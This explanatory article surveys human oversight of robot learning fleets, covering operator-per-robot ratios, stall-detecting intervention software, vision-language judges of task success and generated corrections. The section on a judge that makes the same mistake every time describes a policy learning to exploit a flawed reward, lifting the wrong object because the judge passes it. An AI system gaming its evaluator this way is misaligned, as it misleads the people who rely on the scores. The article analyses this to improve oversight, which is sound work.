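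The final policies, trained with up to 96 robots per task, succeeded in 93.3–99.2% of trials on five tasks. The team tested them on two robots not used in training. On phone packaging, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

This removes the need for a skilled operator during that stage, but 96 robots still need many resets. If a trial lasted two minutes and marking and resetting it took ten seconds, one person could serve 13 robots, and the fleet would need eight people. Faults add to the work. On average, one occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes, or about once every 35 hours for each robot.

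### Who is in control in commercial fleets?

Companies were using remote helpers before most of these methods existed. In 2022, Fleet-DAgger listed Amazon, Nimble, Plus One, Waymo and Zoox as companies whose robots, from warehouse robots to self-driving taxis, call on remote people. In the arrangement it describes, the robot is in control by default and hands over to a person when it is at risk or cannot make progress. The paper does not give the number of robots per person at any of these companies.

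At the other extreme, a person steers the robot throughout, so neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is 1. This applies to a worker who repeats a task all day to produce training data, and would also apply to a home-cleaning robot that a remote operator steers from room to room. Each robot in use needs its own operator, though it may look autonomous to a visitor. Keeping one running around the clock would take 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, compared with 0.7 per robot at HELP's ratio of six robots per person.

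A company could not assume the same ratio for robots in people's homes. In HELP, one person did every reset, walking between twelve robots that were close together. A remote operator can steer a robot away from a shelf but may be unable to pick up something it has knocked behind the sofa. The resident would have to do that, and the company's count of operators per robot would not include the resident's time.

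## How much of the overseer's work can software take over?

An on-site or remote overseer has five jobs: noticing trouble, getting the robot out of it, judging whether a trial succeeded, resetting the scene and deciding what the robot should try to do. Progress in automating these jobs has been uneven.

| Job | What software can do | What is left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing trouble | Detect that progress has stalled | Dangers unlike those in its training data |
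| Recovering the robot | Steer it back towards a promising position | Failures with no similar case on record |
| Judging success | Score a video against a written instruction | Finding the mistakes the judge keeps making |
| Resetting the scene | Repeat a scripted motion, or run a second policy that undoes the first | Anything broken, spilled or out of reach |
| Setting the objective | Interpret an instruction | Deciding what matters |

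### Noticing that a robot is stuck

The classifier that imitated a human blocker in video games was meant to detect danger. But an operator at a workbench often steps in when the robot is safe but making no progress. *UniIntervene* (2026), from Nanyang Technological University, adds software to HIL-SERL that detects such stalls and tries to end them.

The researchers first trained a model on recordings of successful and failed trials to estimate a value V. V should climb evenly from 0 to 1 during a successful trial and stay at 0 during a failed one. As the robot practises, the program adds up how far its progress over the last eight steps has fallen short of a minimum rate:

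R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − change in V, i steps ago)

The program takes over when its prediction of R rises above zero. When V is about 0.3 and has been flat for eight steps, R is 0.02 and the program takes over. If V has instead risen by 0.02 at every step, R is −0.06. If it rose by 0.02 for seven steps and then dropped by 0.05, R is −0.01, so that drop alone does not trigger a takeover. The minimum rate at which V must rise to avoid a takeover is low. In one successful trial, the arm inserted a memory card in 42 steps, with an average gain of about 0.024 per step.

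On two tasks, the trigger scored 0.88 out of 1 for matching the moments that the researchers had marked as needing help. They had marked them by applying rules to the program's own value estimates, so the score doesn't show whether a person would have stepped in at the same moments.

### Steering it back

To recover, the program uses a memory of 120 to 240 pairs of situations per task. Each pair contains a situation from an earlier trial and a much better one that the robot reached later in the same trial. The program finds the pair whose first situation looks most like the present one, and a separate policy steers the arm towards that pair's second situation. When the researchers removed this memory, the trigger worked as well as before, but average success on two tasks fell from 95% to 85%.

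Across five tasks on a physical arm, the paper reports that humans controlled 14.6% of steps with its method and 34.3% with HIL-SERL, a relative reduction of 57%. That figure leaves out any human help in the earlier recordings that filled the method's memory. The success rate was 88%, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, a relative gain of 8.6%. With 100 tests per method, that gain could be due to chance.

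UniIntervene's value model and memory stay fixed while the robot improves, so help that suits a beginner may get in the way later. Its successor from October 2026, *UniIntervene++*, learns during practice which of three controllers should run the arm:

- the policy that is learning the task
- a correction that steers the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration
- a task-specific program that combines ready-made movements, such as opening the gripper, with estimates of where the objects are

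The scheduler that chooses between them incurs a small penalty for using either kind of help. It could still keep choosing help without testing whether the policy has improved, so it must periodically let the policy run alone. The policy passes if it covers enough of the demonstrated path without straying too far. The unassisted periods get longer after several passes in a row and shorter after a safety failure. The scheduler does not control the human override, which a person can use at any time.

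| | HIL-SERL | UniIntervene | UniIntervene++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| June study: success | 81% | 88% | Not tested |
| June study: steps under human control | 34.3% | 14.6% | Not tested |
| October study: success | 83.7% | 83.7% | 89.7% |
| October study: steps under human control | 54.0% | 18.8% | 0.8% |

The October study shared three of its five tasks with the June study. UniIntervene again needed far less human control than HIL-SERL, but it no longer had a higher success rate. The size of the reduction in human control is also uncertain, because HIL-SERL's human share on wiping a whiteboard was 30.5% in June and 63.1% in October. UniIntervene's was 10.9% both times, so the researchers may have reused the earlier measurement.

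With UniIntervene++, software or a person still helped in 56% of training steps, and nearly all of that help came from software. As the policy's success at moving a ring rose from zero to 88%, its share of control rose from 36% to 91%. Having help mattered more than its timing. Choosing controllers at random with fixed odds gave 75% success on the ring task and 80% on folding a towel, compared with 88% and 85% for the learned scheduler, but success on both tasks was zero without the task-specific program. The 0.8% figure does not include the work of preparing that program for each task.

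### Judging whether the task is done

HIL-SERL needs a new success classifier for every task. A general judge would make these classifiers unnecessary. It is a vision-language model that scores a video of a trial against a written instruction.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to score finished trials from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). Most robot recordings show successes, so the team turned some of them into failures by cutting the video short or changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to "clean the pot".

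On 2,831 test videos, the larger of the team's two models was off by 0.67 points on average. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics, was off by 0.91. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, but it had also helped to write and screen many of the test labels, which probably improved its score. These rival models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more accurate. The accuracy of the team's larger model also varied widely between sets of recordings, with an average error of 0.1 points on one and 1.4 on another.

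The Gemini model's mistakes would have been obvious to a person. It gave 5 points to a robot that had left a drawer shut and 2 points to one that had opened it. When the researchers asked it to describe the video of the shut drawer, it described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. It also gave full marks for placing a toy monkey on a towel when the monkey was still hanging in the air.

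Lee and colleagues then let a physical arm practise two tasks with different judges.

| Judge during practice | Monkey onto towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 tests, so chance could explain the gaps between the person and RoboReward, but not the larger gaps between the person and Gemini.

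The automatic judge saved very little human time here. The arm practised for 6,000 steps in trials of at most 70 steps, so there were at least 86 trials. Marking 86 trials at three seconds each would take a person just over four minutes, and someone who has to reset the scene anyway can mark the trial at the same time. An automatic judge therefore becomes much more valuable once resets are automatic too.

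### Learning to judge from failures

A successful trial can be labelled as 0% complete at the start and 100% at the end, but it is hard to say how complete a failed one is. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by also training a model to compare pairs of videos and pick the video that showed the instruction being carried out better. The team used more than a million recordings, including many failures, and played parts of successful videos backwards to show progress being undone.

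In tests on robots and scenes from outside its training data, Robometer ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. It scored 0.64 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, which means about 82% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. RoboReward's two models scored 0.50 and 0.47. Robometer scored 0.31 when trained without comparisons, and 0.54 when trained with comparisons but no failed recordings. The lower score without failed recordings supports Tian and colleagues' argument that such models need examples of real failures.

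Robometer was also tested on detecting failures in 100 trials across seven tasks. It scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that balances catching failures against avoiding false alarms, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward. Robometer's lowest score was 0.58, on folding a towel.

A pretrained robot arm improved from 20% to 85% success on one task in at most 45 minutes when Robometer scored its attempts and people only had to reset the scene. With RoboReward scoring instead, the arm reached only 55%, largely because RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the arm picked up the wrong object. Each such error ended the trial early and rewarded the arm for the wrong behaviour.

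Liang and colleagues note that Robometer cannot sense contact forces or a loosening grip, so it may not detect a failure until it becomes visible. They also did not train it to recognise dangerous states.

### Making corrections without a person

A judge can signal that a robot failed, but not what it should have done. Researchers have tried to help robots learn more from each human correction and, more recently, to learn without human corrections.

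*IntervenGen* (Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2024) turned ten human corrections into 1,000 for robots working from a wrong estimate of an object's position. The program sets up a new scene in simulation, gives the robot a new wrong estimate and lets it make its own mistake. The program then takes the recovery part of a human correction, shifts it to fit the object's true position and replays it. If the robot completes the task, the program adds the recovery to the training data.

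The table shows the results for a simulated task of fitting two pieces together.

| Corrections in the training data | Human time | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 human | 3.6 min | 6% |
| 100 human | 29.9 min | 46% |
| 100 generated from 10 | 3.6 min | 24% |
| 1,000 generated from 10 | 3.6 min | 70% |
| 5,000 generated from 10 | 3.6 min | 88% |

A generated correction taught the robot less than a human one, but it took only computing time to produce. A policy trained in simulation with generated corrections grasped a real block in nine of ten tests, compared with one of ten for a policy trained with only the ten human corrections. The method needs rigid objects, so it would not work for folding a towel. It also needs slow movements and a simulator that provides the position of every object.

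In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the human corrections and replaced the geometry with learned models. They used about a million samples from videos of people handling objects to pretrain a policy, a model that predicts the result of an action, and a model that estimates progress. They then adapted the last two with about 400 attempts that a robot made by itself in three hours.

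After a failed trial, the program takes each moment when the trial was going wrong, finds a similar moment in a successful trial, and generates several actions biased towards what worked there. It predicts the outcome of each action and trains the policy on the most promising one.

In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (2026), each task started with 25 human demonstrations, followed by two rounds of 20 practice trials. Average success over seven tasks on two robots rose from 40% to 81%. According to the paper, nobody corrected the robot during practice, but people reset every scene and marked every trial as a success or failure, so the phrase "without human intervention" on the team's project page is imprecise. On the five tasks with a mobile robot, the success rates before each round imply about 17 failures in 40 practice trials.

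The researchers also tried the proposed actions directly, starting from 30 failed situations. The program's top choice led to a recovery in 19 of them, its middle choice in ten and its lowest choice in one. The choice also mattered for training:

| Action used as the correction | Average success on five tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Highest predicted value | 85% |
| Random | 52% |
| Lowest predicted value | 48% |

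Poorly chosen corrections therefore left the robot worse off than no corrections. The program was also best at repairing small errors. It produced usable corrections for all 14 small deviations the researchers examined, compared with ten of 15 larger ones. In eight other trials, the scene had changed so much that nobody could have completed the task. The program rejected most moments from those trials but still trained on 18% of them, which supplied about 7% of all its corrections.

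### What the instruction leaves out

None of these systems infers what people want beyond the instruction and examples they give. Under RoboReward's scoring guide, for instance, the score depends only on the final state, not on how long the robot took. An arm that carries a full cup over a laptop and sets it down safely would get full marks, even if the instruction said to avoid the laptop, because the cup's path doesn't affect the score.

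### A judge that makes the same mistake every time

Random errors in a judge slow learning but tend to average out. A consistent error can change what the robot learns to do, even if the judge is usually right.

Suppose an arm should pick up a cup but sometimes reaches for a can. It lifts the cup in 50% of attempts and the can, which is easier to grip, in 90%. Judge A misjudges 10% of trials at random. Judge B is always right about the cup but wrongly counts every lift of the can as a success.

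| Invented example | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials passed when the arm reaches for the cup | 50% | 50% |
| Trials passed when the arm reaches for the can | 10% | 90% |
| Trials misjudged at first, when the arm reaches for the can 10% of the time | 10% | 9% |
| Trials misjudged after the arm has learned from the judge | 10% | 90% |

Judge B looks slightly more accurate before practice, but it teaches the arm to pick up the can. In a real case of this, RoboReward gave full marks for the wrong object. If a whole fleet learns from one judge, or from a critic like HELP's that selects the training data, every robot is exposed to the same error.

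Average accuracy is still a useful guide. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, robots generally learned better from more accurate judges, with a correlation of 0.83. But a test on old recordings can't show which of the judge's errors a robot will learn to exploit, so a person should also check trials from late in practice. Watching 60 ten-second trials that the judge has passed takes only ten minutes, but even if all 60 were real successes, the judge could still be wrong about up to 5% of the trials it passes.

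### Fewer interruptions, less practice at noticing

UniIntervene++ provides the best evidence that software can free people to handle the rare cases. Its operators seldom had to make routine corrections, and they took over mainly early in practice, when the policy could still act unsafely. ThriftyDAgger's user study also showed that people can do other work while robots run, provided the robots signal when they need help.

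With less to do, the operator may pay less attention, as people do when they watch for rare events. The ring task took 131 minutes of training, and a person controlled the arm for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. The software saved that person hardly any time if they had to watch throughout. If they could leave, they could respond to an emergency only if the software detected it and called them.

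A weakness of UniIntervene is that it uses the same value estimate to trigger a recovery and to decide which situations are worth returning to. If the estimate for a bad situation is too high, the program may neither step in nor choose a good way out. A separate human override protects against this only if the person notices the problem. The researchers counted how often people took control, but they did not measure how quickly people noticed trouble or how many dangerous moments they missed. The evidence that software reduces the work of steering is therefore much stronger than the evidence that people remain good overseers when they steer less.
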